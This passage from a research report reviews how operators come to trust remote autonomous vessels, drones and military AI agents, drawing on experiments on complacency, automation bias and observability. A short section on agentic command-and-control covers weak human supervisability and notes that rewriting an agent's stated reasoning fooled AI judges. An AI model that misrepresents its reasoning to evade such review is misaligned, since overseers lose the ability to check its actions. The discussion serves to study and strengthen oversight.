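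How a display presents uncertainty also matters. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in probability from 95% to 99% looks small, while the same change expressed as odds, from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1, looks large. Either way, the classifier's error rate falls from 5 in 100 contacts to 1 in 100. They suggest showing ranges or graphics instead of single probabilities, but acknowledge that research doesn't clearly favor one format. They also advise presenting military outcomes as chances of success because people take more risks when the same choice is framed as a possible loss. That advice comes from general research on decisions, and it could worsen overtrust if it draws attention away from how often the machine fails.

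One promising approach is to show how reliable each piece of evidence is. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and others with a scheduling aid that marked its sources green, yellow or red, according to factors such as sensor quality and the age of the information. Under high demand, performance fell less among people who saw the colours than among those who did not. RoboLeader also showed the age of its information, but in hours, which people had to interpret for themselves. That extra step may explain the different results, though the two tasks were too different to be sure.

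Both kinds of display depend on the machine's estimates of its own reliability, which can become inaccurate when conditions change. If designers calibrate the vessel's classifier with data from open water, it may still report 95% confidence in clutter, where it is right only 70% of the time, and the operator would not see the drop in reliability. Before operators rely on these figures, testers should compare reported confidence with actual accuracy for each sea state and type of contact. If the vessel enters untested conditions, a plain warning to that effect would be more useful than a percentage.

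## Trust in machines that are distant, out of contact or hard to inspect

A display can show only what the vessel's sensors record, what the communications link carries and what the software can accurately report about its own decisions. The operator loses information at each step, and a better display can't always restore it. When it can't, the operator has to base trust largely on tests done before the vessel sailed and on records that arrive after the event.

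### Distance and the loss of ship sense

Remote operators lose the "ship sense" that comes from feeling the hull roll and slam, hearing the engine change pitch and watching the waves. An operator ashore still sees the vessel's position, speed, engine readings and camera image, but has to infer the state of the sea and the machinery.

Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, interviewed 11 people about running uncrewed vessels from shore, using a civilian coastal survey as the example. Seven had operated such vessels, and four knew them from development, trials or certification. "You don't have the sound, you don't have the motion of the vessel," one operator said. Another, who had expected a swell of 0.1 metres, could tell from the camera that the waves were higher but not how high, which matters when the vessel is close to its weather limits.

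Engineers also lose cues when they monitor a vessel from shore. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) is a study of civilian ferry services in the Nordic countries, based on visits, observation and interviews with 44 professionals. Engineers on board said they noticed odd sounds and smells before a developing fault set off an alarm. On one hybrid ferry, they estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. An engineer on board can inspect the battery, but an operator ashore has to work out from other sensors whether the battery or its sensor has failed, and may stop a healthy vessel or ignore a real fault.

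One failure can also make an operator doubt the rest of the system. When the ship-tracking display (AIS, which shows the positions that vessels broadcast) stopped working, one of Lynch's operators still trusted the vessel's reported location but little else that it sent back. That was undertrust if only the AIS receiver had broken, but reasonable if the cause was a failing power supply, which could also affect the engine readings.

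Lynch's interviewees protected themselves by cross-checking the radar against AIS, for example, or the measured depth against the chart. This works only if the sources fail independently. If an adversary's transmitter shifts the vessel's satellite-derived position, the chart display and the vessel's own AIS broadcast will both show the same wrong position.

Operators can act on a misleading video feed even when the correct information is in front of them, as happened in a British military accident in June 2018. A crew was training with a Watchkeeper surveillance drone, which was landing automatically in a crosswind. The landing software didn't detect contact with the ground in time, so it abandoned the attempt and began to go around. The camera showed grass that appeared to be still, and air traffic control had reported a touchdown, so the crew concluded that the drone had landed beside the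 runway and cut its engine. It fell from 40 feet, glided across a road and hit a tree. According to Lynch's analysis, which draws on the official accident report, the crew had about six seconds to understand what was happening. Another display showed that the software had abandoned the landing, but the alert was easy to miss.

Designers can restore some of the sensory information that operators lose at a distance. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* reports that panoramic displays, spatial audio and other feedback substantially improved remote operators' situational awareness and reduced their mental load. The cluster is a civilian industry group with an interest in remote operation succeeding, but the result is plausible. However, these systems can relay only what their sensors pick up, so designers have to decide in advance which cues an operator will need, and they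 could easily leave out one such as the smell of burning insulation.

People generally trust remote robots less than nearby ones, according to Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) in *Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams*. Too little trust can be harmful. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which covers 16 search-and-rescue missions, an operator described taking over from robots because the team lacked confidence in their autonomy. The takeovers caused robots to roll over and damaged their hardware.

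### What seafarers expect of autonomous ships

The largest body of opinion on these problems comes from civilian ship officers. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) describes Aalberg and Kongsvik's study of written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. The researchers found 12 themes, including the reliability of automation, human override, backup systems, emergencies and bad weather. One officer asked how a ship would handle a total power failure. Another didn't want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres if that ship hadn't taken the bad-weather route that crews use.

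Many officers worried most about themselves, because they expected to lose skills and alertness if they sat watching a system that was supposed to warn them about everything. That concern applies even to a perfectly reliable ship, because the operator still has to be ready to step in if needed.

An earlier survey, also reported by Norwegian SciTech News, found that bridge officers relied on the automation they already had, such as advanced autopilots, but strongly doubted that autonomous ships would improve safety. They were distinguishing between systems, a sign that their trust had some resolution. But few autonomous ships existed, and *Seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships* warns that the officers' views may rest on rumour and vague impressions. Among the officers who took most pride in their profession, the younger ones had the least faith in autonomy, perhaps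 because they had more of a career to lose.

These surveys measure the level of trust but not its calibration, and they don't cover naval operators. Lynch cites a separate finding that Royal Navy personnel underused several automated systems because they didn't trust them or fully understand what they could do.

### Delays and gaps in communication

A vessel over the horizon depends on radio or satellite links that can slow down, drop out or fail. In war, an adversary may jam them, or commanders may order radio silence so that transmissions don't reveal the vessel's position.

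Even short delays matter when an operator has to take control. Remote pilotage specialists told Man and Persson that a delay of more than about one second might be unacceptable during time-critical manoeuvres. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) gave 32 people in a civilian ship simulator either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event, and found that they performed worse with less time. If the picture is five seconds old and a command takes another five seconds to arrive, the operator has only 10 seconds of a 20-second window left to decide what to do.

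During longer gaps in communication, operators have to interpret a machine's silence. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) describes Webb and Hunt's experiment with interrupted communications in more detail. The participants, all but two of them members of the public, searched a mock fire scene while researchers secretly drove the robots. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes but continued their own search.

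Participants who lost contact sent the robots an average of about 35 messages, compared with about 12 in the other group, and took about two minutes longer to finish. They also reported lower trust afterwards. Some of that fall was reasonable, since a robot that doesn't come when a firefighter calls is less useful. But the tablet answered each call with "Robot is unavailable", and some people took this to mean the robots were rude or selfish, while others supposed the robots had something more important to do. Several participants said their trust partly recovered once the robots responded again, and one put theirs at about half its earlier level.

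Operators make a similar mistake if they take an unexplained change of plan for a fault. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) gives the example of an underwater vehicle that breaks off its transit and surfaces for a satellite position fix. The operator may not know why, because underwater links are slow and unreliable. The paper argues that such surprises reduce trust and lead operators to interrupt missions unnecessarily. It gives this as its reason for developing automatic explanations but does not measure the effect.

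Software can estimate what a machine is doing when operators lose contact with it. The shipping magazine Hansa (2021) describes a plan to use a digital twin, a computer model of the ship, to keep operators in the loop when communications fail and the ship has to operate on its own. Operators could mistake the model's forecasts for observations, because the two can look the same.

Suppose the patrol vessel reports once an hour. At 08:00 it is heading east along its planned route at 10 knots, its top speed, and the digital twin projects the same course and speed forward. The vessel is allowed to leave the route to inspect a contact. Distances here are in nautical miles.

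| Time | What the vessel does | What the operator's screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Sends its report and heads east | Reported position, at the start of the leg |
| 08:12 | Detects a contact 2 miles along the route and turns south for a camera image | Estimated position, 2 miles along the route |
| 08:30 | Labels the contact a fishing boat, 3 miles south of the route, and turns east again | Estimated position, 5 miles along the route |
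| 08:45 | Continues east, still 3 miles south of the route | Estimated position, 7.5 miles along the route |
| 09:00 | Reports from 7 miles east and 3 miles south of its 08:00 position | Reported position, 4.2 miles from the estimate of 10 miles along the route |

From 08:30 onwards, the estimate is wrong by 4.2 miles. To show the uncertainty, a display would have to cover the whole area the vessel could have reached, which is a circle with a radius equal to its top speed multiplied by the time since its last report. The circle covers 79 square miles after 30 minutes and 177 after 45. The operator can't stop the detour either, because an order issued at 08:10 has to wait until 09:00.

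At 09:00 the operator learns where the vessel is but has to work out why it is there. A report with only a position and "all systems normal" does not show whether the vessel inspected a contact, drifted in a current or lost its satellite fix. An operator who suspects a fault may recall a vessel that acted within its orders. A line of text such as "08:12, left route to inspect contact" would prevent that mistake and use very little bandwidth.

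Overtrust is harder to prevent because some decisions don't affect the vessel's track. If the vessel detected a second contact at 08:50 and decided not to inspect it, a position report would look the same as if the contact had never been there. An operator who counts each quiet hour as a success will base their trust on biased evidence.

The delay also makes it harder to check the label "fishing boat". The vessel is now 5 miles past the place where it classified the contact and would need half an hour to get back. By then, a boat moving at 8 knots could be 8 miles from that spot. If the vessel saved a camera image at 08:30, the operator could examine it without sending the vessel back.

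### Decisions that an operator cannot inspect

Even with a perfect link, the operator would still be unsure why the vessel acted as it did. Engineers train a learned model on examples instead of writing its rules, and the result may depend on millions of numbers that mean nothing to a person individually. Zhang and colleagues, in the review of remote ship operation cited earlier, write that skewed training data can hide biases in such a model, and that crews on nearby ships can't predict the vessel's actions any better than the remote operator can.

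*Trustworthy AI*, written by the former Royal Navy captain Ben Keith for the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash, gives an example from early trials of an autonomous naval vessel in the Solent, off southern England. The vessel was moving fast through empty water when it suddenly stopped. A coastguard helicopter then crossed its bow at 100 feet and 100 knots. The helicopter carried an AIS transmitter, and the vessel had apparently treated it as a very fast ship.

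Giving way was probably the right response to a ship doing 100 knots. A shore operator who saw only the stop might have suspected an engine fault, while one who saw only that the vessel avoided the helicopter might have credited it with good judgement. Keith considers a correct action based on a wrong interpretation more insidious than an obvious mistake, because nobody has a reason to correct the error.

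Asking the machine for its reasons may not help, because its explanation may not come from the process that produced the decision. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) describes MIRIAM, a system that answers operators' questions about uncrewed vehicles. To build its explanations, the developers had an expert watch mission videos and say aloud why the vehicle was probably doing what it did. This method works with any software, including learned models, because it doesn't use the software's internal workings.

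*Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) reports that MIRIAM's explanations marginally improved operators' understanding of what the vehicles were doing and how they worked. But the explanations describe what a vehicle without faults would normally be doing in that situation, so the operator may get the same reassuring answer when a fault causes the same behavior.

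### Supervising teams of software agents

Armed forces are beginning to use AI agents in command and control, the work of directing forces and adjusting plans. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and may hand parts of the job to other agents. In June 2026, the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

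Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices to find out what testers assume about the systems they test. One assumption is supervisability, which means that a person has enough time, authority and understanding of the system to step in before harm occurs. The researchers argue that AI agents weaken this assumption because people can't fully see how agents reach decisions, agents that keep memories may behave differently from one week to the next, and agents that delegate to each other can act faster than a person can review.

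The paper does not test any of this on military operators. Its discussion of supervisability draws on earlier research into automation, remote supervision and explanations, and its military examples are invented. The closest evidence it cites concerns software and web agents, whose users tend to check selectively because they can't inspect everything. Richard and colleagues state that they do not assess supervisability. Measuring it would require human-subject methods outside their review, and operators can't calibrate their reliance on a system until testers have established a stable level of performance.

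The argument is still strong on one point, that an operator's approval shows little about oversight. In one of the invented cases, software continually reassigns tasks as units' conditions change. If it produced 240 proposals an hour and an officer needed 30 seconds to judge each one, the officer could review only half of them. Approval rates would rise if the software became more reliable, but also if the officer stopped reading the proposals. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. Planted errors would also help, since a rejection rate near zero might mean only that the software is good.

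In another case, an agent changes the commander's priorities. It may have adapted sensibly to new intelligence, or it may have made a serious error by misunderstanding what the commander wants. An operator who sees only the new list of priorities can't tell which happened. The operator also needs to know what information changed and which of the commander's instructions the agent was applying.

### Substitutes for live observation

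Operators can still have good reasons to trust a machine they can't watch closely. They can use tests before a mission to estimate how often it fails in similar conditions. If the patrol vessel completes 300 one-hour test legs without breaking a rule, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1% per leg. Over a 48-hour patrol, a rate of 1% would still mean a 38% chance of at least one failure. These estimates assume that the legs are independent and that the patrol resembles the tests. Richard and colleagues propose that test evidence for agents should have an expiry date, because an agent that accumulates memory can change without a software update.

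Watching tests can also teach operators what normal behaviour looks like. The search-and-rescue operators said they learned to trust the robots' autonomy faster when they watched autonomous runs on courses like the ones they had completed themselves. One of Lynch's interviewees wanted trainees to learn in a simulator how quickly a survey vessel turns at the end of a search line, so that they wouldn't mistake an ordinary turn for a fault.

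Mission limits give an operator reason to believe that the vessel won't do certain things, as long as it can recognise and obey those limits. In the hourly example, an order to stay within 4 miles of the route would reduce the area where the vessel might be at 08:45 from 177 to about 114 square miles. Frazer-Nash suggests restricting the operating area, or putting a human supervisor on board, when tests can't provide enough assurance.

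Brutzman (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, describes work at the Naval Postgraduate School on orders that both officers and robots can read. Each order sets a goal, such as searching area A, and specifies what the robot should do next if it succeeds or fails. Officers add constraints, and software checks the whole mission for contradictions. An officer should be able to read the mission beforehand and say that the team could carry it out without the robot. Someone who has approved such a mission knows which branches the robot may follow while out of contact, but not which one it has taken.

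The check covers the robot's orders but not its perception. Under one of Brutzman's rules, a vehicle may perform a mission only if it can identify every constraint attached to it, but the project's formal logic couldn't express that rule. This gap is serious for learned classifiers. An order to stay a mile away from fishing boats is clear, but a vessel that correctly identifies only 70% of contacts in clutter will sometimes break it without detecting the violation.

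An operator can use logs to establish what the vessel recorded and did, provided that the clock is accurate and nobody has altered the file. In Brutzman's scheme, orders and recorded results use the same language, which makes them easier to compare. A log doesn't prove that the sensors were right. The Solent vessel's log might have shown a nonexistent ship travelling at 100 knots. Engineers could investigate by replaying the recorded data without the helicopter's AIS signal. If the vessel no longer stopped, they would have evidence of the cause that didn't depend on explanations generated by the software.

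Reviewers should treat an agent's written reasoning with more caution than a record of its actions. Richard and colleagues cite research on AI models that judge agents' work, which found that changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the rate of false positives by up to 90%. A reviewer, human or machine, should therefore establish what the agent did and which data it used before reading its explanation.

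After-action review compares these records with what was there. It can justify a belief about the decisions that reviewers could check, and about later missions if the software and conditions are similar, but it comes too late to protect the patrol already under way. For the 09:00 report, reviewers would need to find out whether the contact was a fishing boat and whether the vessel had passed over others it should have inspected. After repeated failures, one of Lynch's interviewees would rebuild trust through small trials before returning a vessel to full operations. If reviewers find the cause of a failure, the team can use it to decide which conditions to include in those trials.

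## How task complexity changes trust and reliance

An operator with a good link and a clear display may still accept a wrong label because there are too many contacts to check, interpreting one contact depends on another, or the situation changes before the operator can act. These pressures can change how much an operator relies on a machine without changing how much the operator trusts it.

### Three ways to make a watch more complex

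Suppose the operator ashore is watching eight contacts through the patrol vessel's sensors. Each holds a steady course and has nothing to do with the others. Checking a label takes three minutes, so checking all eight takes 24. Wood's three dimensions of complexity (components, coordination and change) suggest three ways to make this watch harder:

- The number of contacts could rise to 24. Each label is as easy to check as before, but a full round now takes 72 minutes.
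- The contacts could depend on each other. Three small boats keeping pace with a larger one may be a fishing fleet, or smugglers meeting their supply ship, and checking any one of them alone won't settle it.
- The contacts could change faster. If they alter course and speed every ten minutes, a label checked at the start of a 24-minute round may be out of date before the round is over.

These changes often occur together. Eight contacts form 28 possible pairs and 24 form 276, so the operator has many more relationships to consider when the sea is crowded, even if only a few of them matter.

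*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, uses a similar scheme by Miller. Miller's scheme also counts components and the links between them, but its third part is the variety of behaviour that components can show, rather than speed. A boat that does something new once an hour may be harder to understand than one that switches every minute between two familiar manoeuvres, even though it changes less often.

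Fast change also makes planning harder. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment by Tulga and Sheridan in which busy people planned less far ahead as new tasks arrived faster. In another, by Moray and others, people who knew the best rule for scheduling their work couldn't follow it under enough time pressure and used worse ones instead. Operators under similar pressure could fail to follow a standing order about which contacts to check first.

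### Four routes from complexity to reliance

Task complexity can lower the machine's accuracy, reduce operators' confidence in themselves, draw their attention away from monitoring, and make errors harder to recognise. Lower machine accuracy is a reason to rely on the machine less, but the other three effects can make operators rely on it more.

The vessel's classifier is right 95% of the time in open water and 70% in clutter. An operator who would be right 80% of the time in both conditions, judging from the same sensor picture, should accept the classifier's answer in open water and prefer their own in clutter.

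But clutter usually makes the operator's own judgement worse too, so the classifier may still be the better choice. Operators can't see these percentages, so they have to act on how confident they feel. An operator might rate trust in the classifier at 80 out of 100 and self-confidence at 75. In clutter, trust falls to 60 and self-confidence to 40. The gap has grown from 5 points to 20, so this operator may rely on the classifier more while trusting it less. The extra reliance is sensible if self-confidence has fallen in line with ability, but a mistake if it has fallen much further.

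Demands on an operator's attention can change reliance even when trust and self-confidence stay the same. Suppose 40 contacts appear in an hour, the classifier mislabels 12, and checking each one takes four minutes. An operator with no other duties can check 15 contacts and, choosing at random, will catch 4.5 errors on average. If other duties take 40 minutes, the operator can check only five and will catch 1.5 on average. The share of labels that the operator accepts unchecked rises from 63% to 88%.

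Complexity can also make an error harder to recognise even when the operator is looking. In 1995, the crew of an American Airlines flight running late accepted an unfamiliar approach to Cali, Colombia. As Cummings and colleagues recount, the captain typed the first letter of a waypoint's name and took the navigation computer's first suggestion, a point 132 miles from Cali. The aircraft turned the wrong way. The crew realised something was wrong but not what, and by the time they turned back they were among mountains and hit one.

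Because these effects pull in different directions, distrust and lack of time can cancel out and leave the acceptance rate unchanged.

### Monitoring with other work to do

The classic evidence on attention comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a desktop flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

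After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Variable performance may keep operators more alert. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable.

The researchers called the poor monitoring "complacency", which suggests too much trust. But having to fly while monitoring increased people's workload without making the monitored system more complex. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of later studies, also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

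Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, varied the complexity of the monitoring task. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. They monitored worse when the displays were more cognitively demanding, when the system was more reliable, and as they gained experience with it. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a dissertation using the same design, ranks complexity among the most important influences on monitoring. Performance on the demanding displays also kept getting worse with experience.

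Trust rose with the system's reliability, as it should, and people who trusted the system more monitored it less well. Bailey and Scerbo link the rise in trust to reliability, so the demanding displays may have led to missed failures because they took more effort to read rather than because they raised trust. A system that rarely fails also needs fewer checks, so less monitoring isn't always a fault. Whether operators were checking too little depends on how much harm a missed failure would do.

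Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people would catch a single failure over three sessions. This is closer to what operators would see in service than a failure every few minutes, but it gives only one result per person, a catch or a miss. If 10 out of 20 operators caught such a failure, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

### More aircraft and a suspect adviser

The clearest case of reliance rising without trust comes from *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), an Air Force thesis supervised by David Biros. Daly tested 40 Air Force graduate students and officer cadets on a simulator for weapons directors, who guide fighters from a radar aircraft. Software recommended which aircraft to send against which enemy, and participants could accept the recommendations or direct the aircraft themselves.

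Before the main session, half the participants read that the system had been down because of an information attack and that its recommendations might be unreliable. In the session, half of those who had read this and half of those who hadn't handled about 2.5 times as many friendly and enemy aircraft as the other participants. Each of the four combinations had ten people.

| Briefing and task load | Trust afterwards (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
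|---|---|---|
| No attack, fewer aircraft | 4.72 | 82% |
| No attack, more aircraft | 4.90 | 84% |
| Suspected attack, fewer aircraft | 3.54 | 42% |
| Suspected attack, more aircraft | 3.38 | 62% |

The warning lowered trust by more than a point and sharply reduced reliance. Among people who had read it, those with more aircraft accepted 20 percentage points more of the advice than those with fewer, although they did not trust the system more.

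Participants probably accepted the automation's recommendations partly because it took less effort. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks and careful positioning, while a single menu item accepted every current recommendation at once. Daly suggests that busy participants also lost track of the situation and used the automation to keep up. In either case, participants could accept the recommendations while still doubting them.

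Across all 40 people, trust and use correlated strongly (r = 0.68). This doesn't establish that trust drives reliance, because the warning lowered both, which would produce a correlation even if differences in trust within each group had no effect on use.

Extra aircraft appeared to make people accept more advice only when they doubted the system. The evidence for that contrast is borderline (p ≈ 0.055, calculated from the averages and spread that Daly reports). People who had read no warning also already accepted so much advice that there was less room for an increase.

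The experiment can't show who relied on the system appropriately, because the warning was fictional and the software was not tampered with. The computers weren't powerful enough to simulate an attack. In a real attack, the extra 20 points of acceptance could have included accepting a lot of bad advice.

### Eight drones instead of four

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) also increased the number of machines but found no change in reliance. Their 28 participants, 11 of them with military service, used simulated drones to find 20 tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Each person flew two missions with four drones and two with eight, and the eight-drone missions covered an area almost twice as large. Software suggested flight paths, switching every three minutes between good paths and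 poor ones, which might cross smoke or leave the search area.

People found 91% of the survivors with four drones and 83% with eight. Some of that drop probably came from the larger area, where the same 20 survivors were spread more thinly. Neither trust nor responses to the suggestions differed between the two kinds of mission.

Participants apparently still had time to check the suggestions. They opened 81% of the 841 sets before deciding and accepted only 23 sets unread. After looking, they accepted good suggestions much more often than poor ones. The extra drones raised their workload ratings only slightly, from about 51 to 57 out of 100 (p = 0.057). Hartzler and colleagues conclude that the load was too low and plan to increase it. They warn against increasing it too much, because a constantly overloaded person will accept advice regardless of trust.

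The software also had a flaw that shows how rapid change can make a machine less reliable. Each suggested path began where the drone was when the software made the suggestion. The drones flew at 25 metres per second and a suggestion could stay open for a minute, so a good suggestion could become a poor one while the operator was busy with another drone. By the time the operator accepted it, the drone could be 1.5 kilometres past the starting point and have to fly back.

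### Self-confidence and perceived difficulty

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, studied how people use optional automation. In the first of three experiments, participants managed a simulated warehouse at two levels of workload. They used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. The higher workload did not change how much they used it, but it did not change their self-confidence either.

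In the second experiment, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Automation use differed between the easiest and the hardest levels, which suggests that people adjust only when a change in difficulty is large enough to notice. Patton measured trust and self-confidence only at the end, so this experiment can't show whether either changed with the difficulty. In the third experiment, which used the same task, participants' perceived workload influenced their use of the automation, as did changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence.

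These results suggest that complexity affects reliance partly through what operators believe about the task and themselves. An operator whose workload builds gradually over a watch may not notice and may keep working the same way long after conditions have changed.

### Missile retargeting and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. Cummings and colleagues divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for example by sending a badly placed missile because the software chose it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the software raised no alert.

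Cummings found evidence of automation bias when a decision aid recommended a single course of action to people redirecting missiles in flight to newly discovered targets. An operator who sees only one recommendation has to work out the alternatives to discover that one of them is better. With two new targets, there are 56 ways to assign a different missile to each if the operator has 8 missiles and 240 if the operator has 16, so doubling the missiles more than quadruples the options to compare.

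In an experiment that did vary the number of missiles, Cummings and Guerlain had people supervise 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles, with new targets arriving every two or four minutes. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both arrival rates. This shows that adding elements can overload a supervisor who doesn't steer anything by hand. It does not show that people with 16 missiles accepted more bad advice, so the two findings together make it plausible that complexity increases automation bias but don't demonstrate it.

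Other laboratory studies have found the same bias. In one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, a monitoring aid improved performance while it worked. When it missed an event or gave wrong advice, people made significantly more errors, even though reliable evidence was available. Commercial pilots in a study by Layton, Smith and McCoy accepted poor flight plans from a computer. Cummings and colleagues note that all these studies put people under time pressure, which makes it hard to say how much of the bias would remain without that pressure.

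### Treating several drones as one

A supervisor of several machines also has to remember which ones are reliable. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), an Air Force-funded report, describes an experiment in which 161 students monitored four simulated drones. Recognition software on each drone labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. The students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking.

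For some students, one drone's labels were right only 70% of the time while the other three drones made no errors. Students who received no information about accuracy gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked them about equally often. Those who knew each drone's accuracy, and learned after each answer whether it was right, trusted the unreliable drone less, but their decisions improved only slightly.

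Averaged over the four drones, the software was right 92.5% of the time. Someone who expects that accuracy from each drone overtrusts the one that made errors by 22.5 percentage points and undertrusts the other three, which were never wrong, by 7.5. Their trust has poor resolution between machines, rather than between conditions, because it doesn't reflect the differences in the drones' accuracy. Checking all four drones equally also wastes three-quarters of the checks on those three.

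The experiment varied reliability and information but not task complexity, because every student had four drones. Telling eight or sixteen drones apart is presumably harder, but an experiment would have to vary the number of drones to test this.

### Risk and stakes

In a second experiment, Shaw varied only how much money participants could lose. Thirty participants each received $50. Some would lose $10 of it if they scored below a set level, and others would lose $40. Each participant used four drones to defend one zone against enemy aircraft, while an automated teammate used four more to defend the next zone. Participants could cross over to destroy enemies in the teammate's zone.

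When people had $40 at stake, they crossed over more often and fewer enemies got through, but they did not score significantly higher. Shaw interprets the extra interventions as a sign of lower trust and warns that operators may rely too little on automation when stakes are high.

The points system allows a rough test of that reading. A "red" enemy in the teammate's zone was worth 50 points if the teammate destroyed it and 30 if the participant did, and cost 30 if it got through. If the teammate destroys such an enemy with probability p, and the participant would always succeed, the two choices are equal when:

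50p − 30(1 − p) = 30, so p = 0.75

The calculation gives the same result for the less valuable "orange" enemies, so stepping in pays only if the teammate stops fewer than 75% of enemies and the participant's own zone stays safe in the meantime. The amount of money at stake doesn't affect this threshold, but it could make people willing to work harder, so some of the extra interventions may reflect effort rather than distrust.

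Higher stakes can also leave people's choices unchanged. In *You Want Me to Use THAT Robot?* (Yagoda, 2013), 329 people recruited online judged whether they would use various ground robots for tasks such as bomb disposal. Each robot suited only some of its tasks. The robot's profile showed a high or low level of risk and invented star ratings from past operators, which were meant to create low, medium or high trust.

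High risk made people less willing to use a robot that didn't suit the task, and the average score fell from 251 to 224. But when past operators had rated the robot highly, risk made no significant difference, even for unsuitable robots. A robot's good reputation on one kind of task may therefore carry over to another that it doesn't suit. The evidence is modest, because the score also included opinions on the robot's usefulness and ease of use, and the participants earned 80 cents each and had nothing to lose.

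In *Exploring Trust in Unmanned Systems with the Maritime Unmanned System Trust Game*, NATO researchers de Rosa and Strode (2022) describe three table-top exercises about using uncrewed vessels. Military and civilian players first ranked the factors that matter for trust, placing reliability and failure rates at the top. Task complexity made the overall top ten only because of the military players' rankings; the civilians' top ten did not include it.

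The players then chose between crewed, uncrewed and mixed forces as the threat in the scenario grew, and recorded what influenced each choice. They tended to choose mixed forces. They often cited endurance and the operator's situational awareness, but seldom cited failure rates, which they had just ranked among the most important factors for trust. The game collected opinions and did not measure how trust changed with the threat. Still, it suggests that what commanders say about trust poorly predicts which forces they will deploy.

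### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments changed different things. Only some changed the complexity of the task, and those that added aircraft, drones or missiles also increased workload.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Type of change | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Monitoring alone or alongside manual tasks | Workload | More missed failures with manual tasks |
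| Bailey and Scerbo | Mental demands of monitoring | Complexity | Poorer monitoring of demanding displays |
| Daly | Number of aircraft | Complexity and workload | More reliance on a suspect aid, same trust |
| Hartzler and colleagues | Number of drones and size of area | Complexity and workload | Same reliance, same trust |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Number of missiles and rate of new targets | Complexity and workload | Worse performance with 16 missiles |
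| Patton, hostile ships | Four levels of difficulty | Difficulty | Use differed between the extremes |
| Shaw, four drones | One drone's reliability, and information about it | Neither complexity nor workload | Trust more selective with information |
| Shaw, two zones | Money at stake | Stakes | More intervention |
| Yagoda | Stated risk and past ratings | Risk and trust | Risk mattered little when trust was high |

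The effort needed to check advice plausibly explains the contrast between the aircraft and drone experiments. In the aircraft task, operators who rejected advice had to direct each aircraft by hand, and they didn't have time to do that when there were more aircraft. In the drone task, opening a suggestion took one click, and people could still do it with eight drones. Adding elements to a task seems to raise reliance once operators run out of time to check the advice or do the work themselves, and to have little effect before that.

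Operators can't tell how accurate a machine is from how busy they are, so their trust should stay the same unless the machine's performance also changes. The military players in the NATO game ranked workload very low among the factors behind trust, which worried de Rosa and Strode because the civilians ranked it highly. The military players' view of trust agrees with the aircraft and drone experiments. It would be dangerous only if they concluded that workload doesn't affect what operators do.

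Combat usually raises workload and stakes together. In these experiments, more aircraft led people to accept more advice from a system they doubted, while more money at stake led people to intervene more. None of the experiments combined the two, so they don't show which effect would be stronger when an overloaded operator faces a decision that could kill someone.

Another experiment could separate complexity from workload by showing the same 24 contacts to either one operator or two who share the checks. If the pair caught more of the classifier's errors, lack of time would be part of the problem. If the pair still missed the smugglers among the fishing boats, adding staff would not be enough, and operators would need a better way to see how the contacts were related.

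## How observability and task complexity combine

The effects of observability and task complexity can't simply be added together, because complexity limits how much of the available information an operator can use. On a quiet night, an operator ashore has time to read why the patrol vessel labelled a contact a fishing boat and to compare that reason with the radar track. With 24 contacts in a crowded strait, the operator may never open the explanation, even if it is one click away.

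### When a check is worth its cost

Verification burden is the time and attention an operator spends checking a machine's decision, plus the risk the check creates. For the patrol vessel, a check might take three minutes of the operator's attention, use fuel on a detour and reveal the vessel's position.

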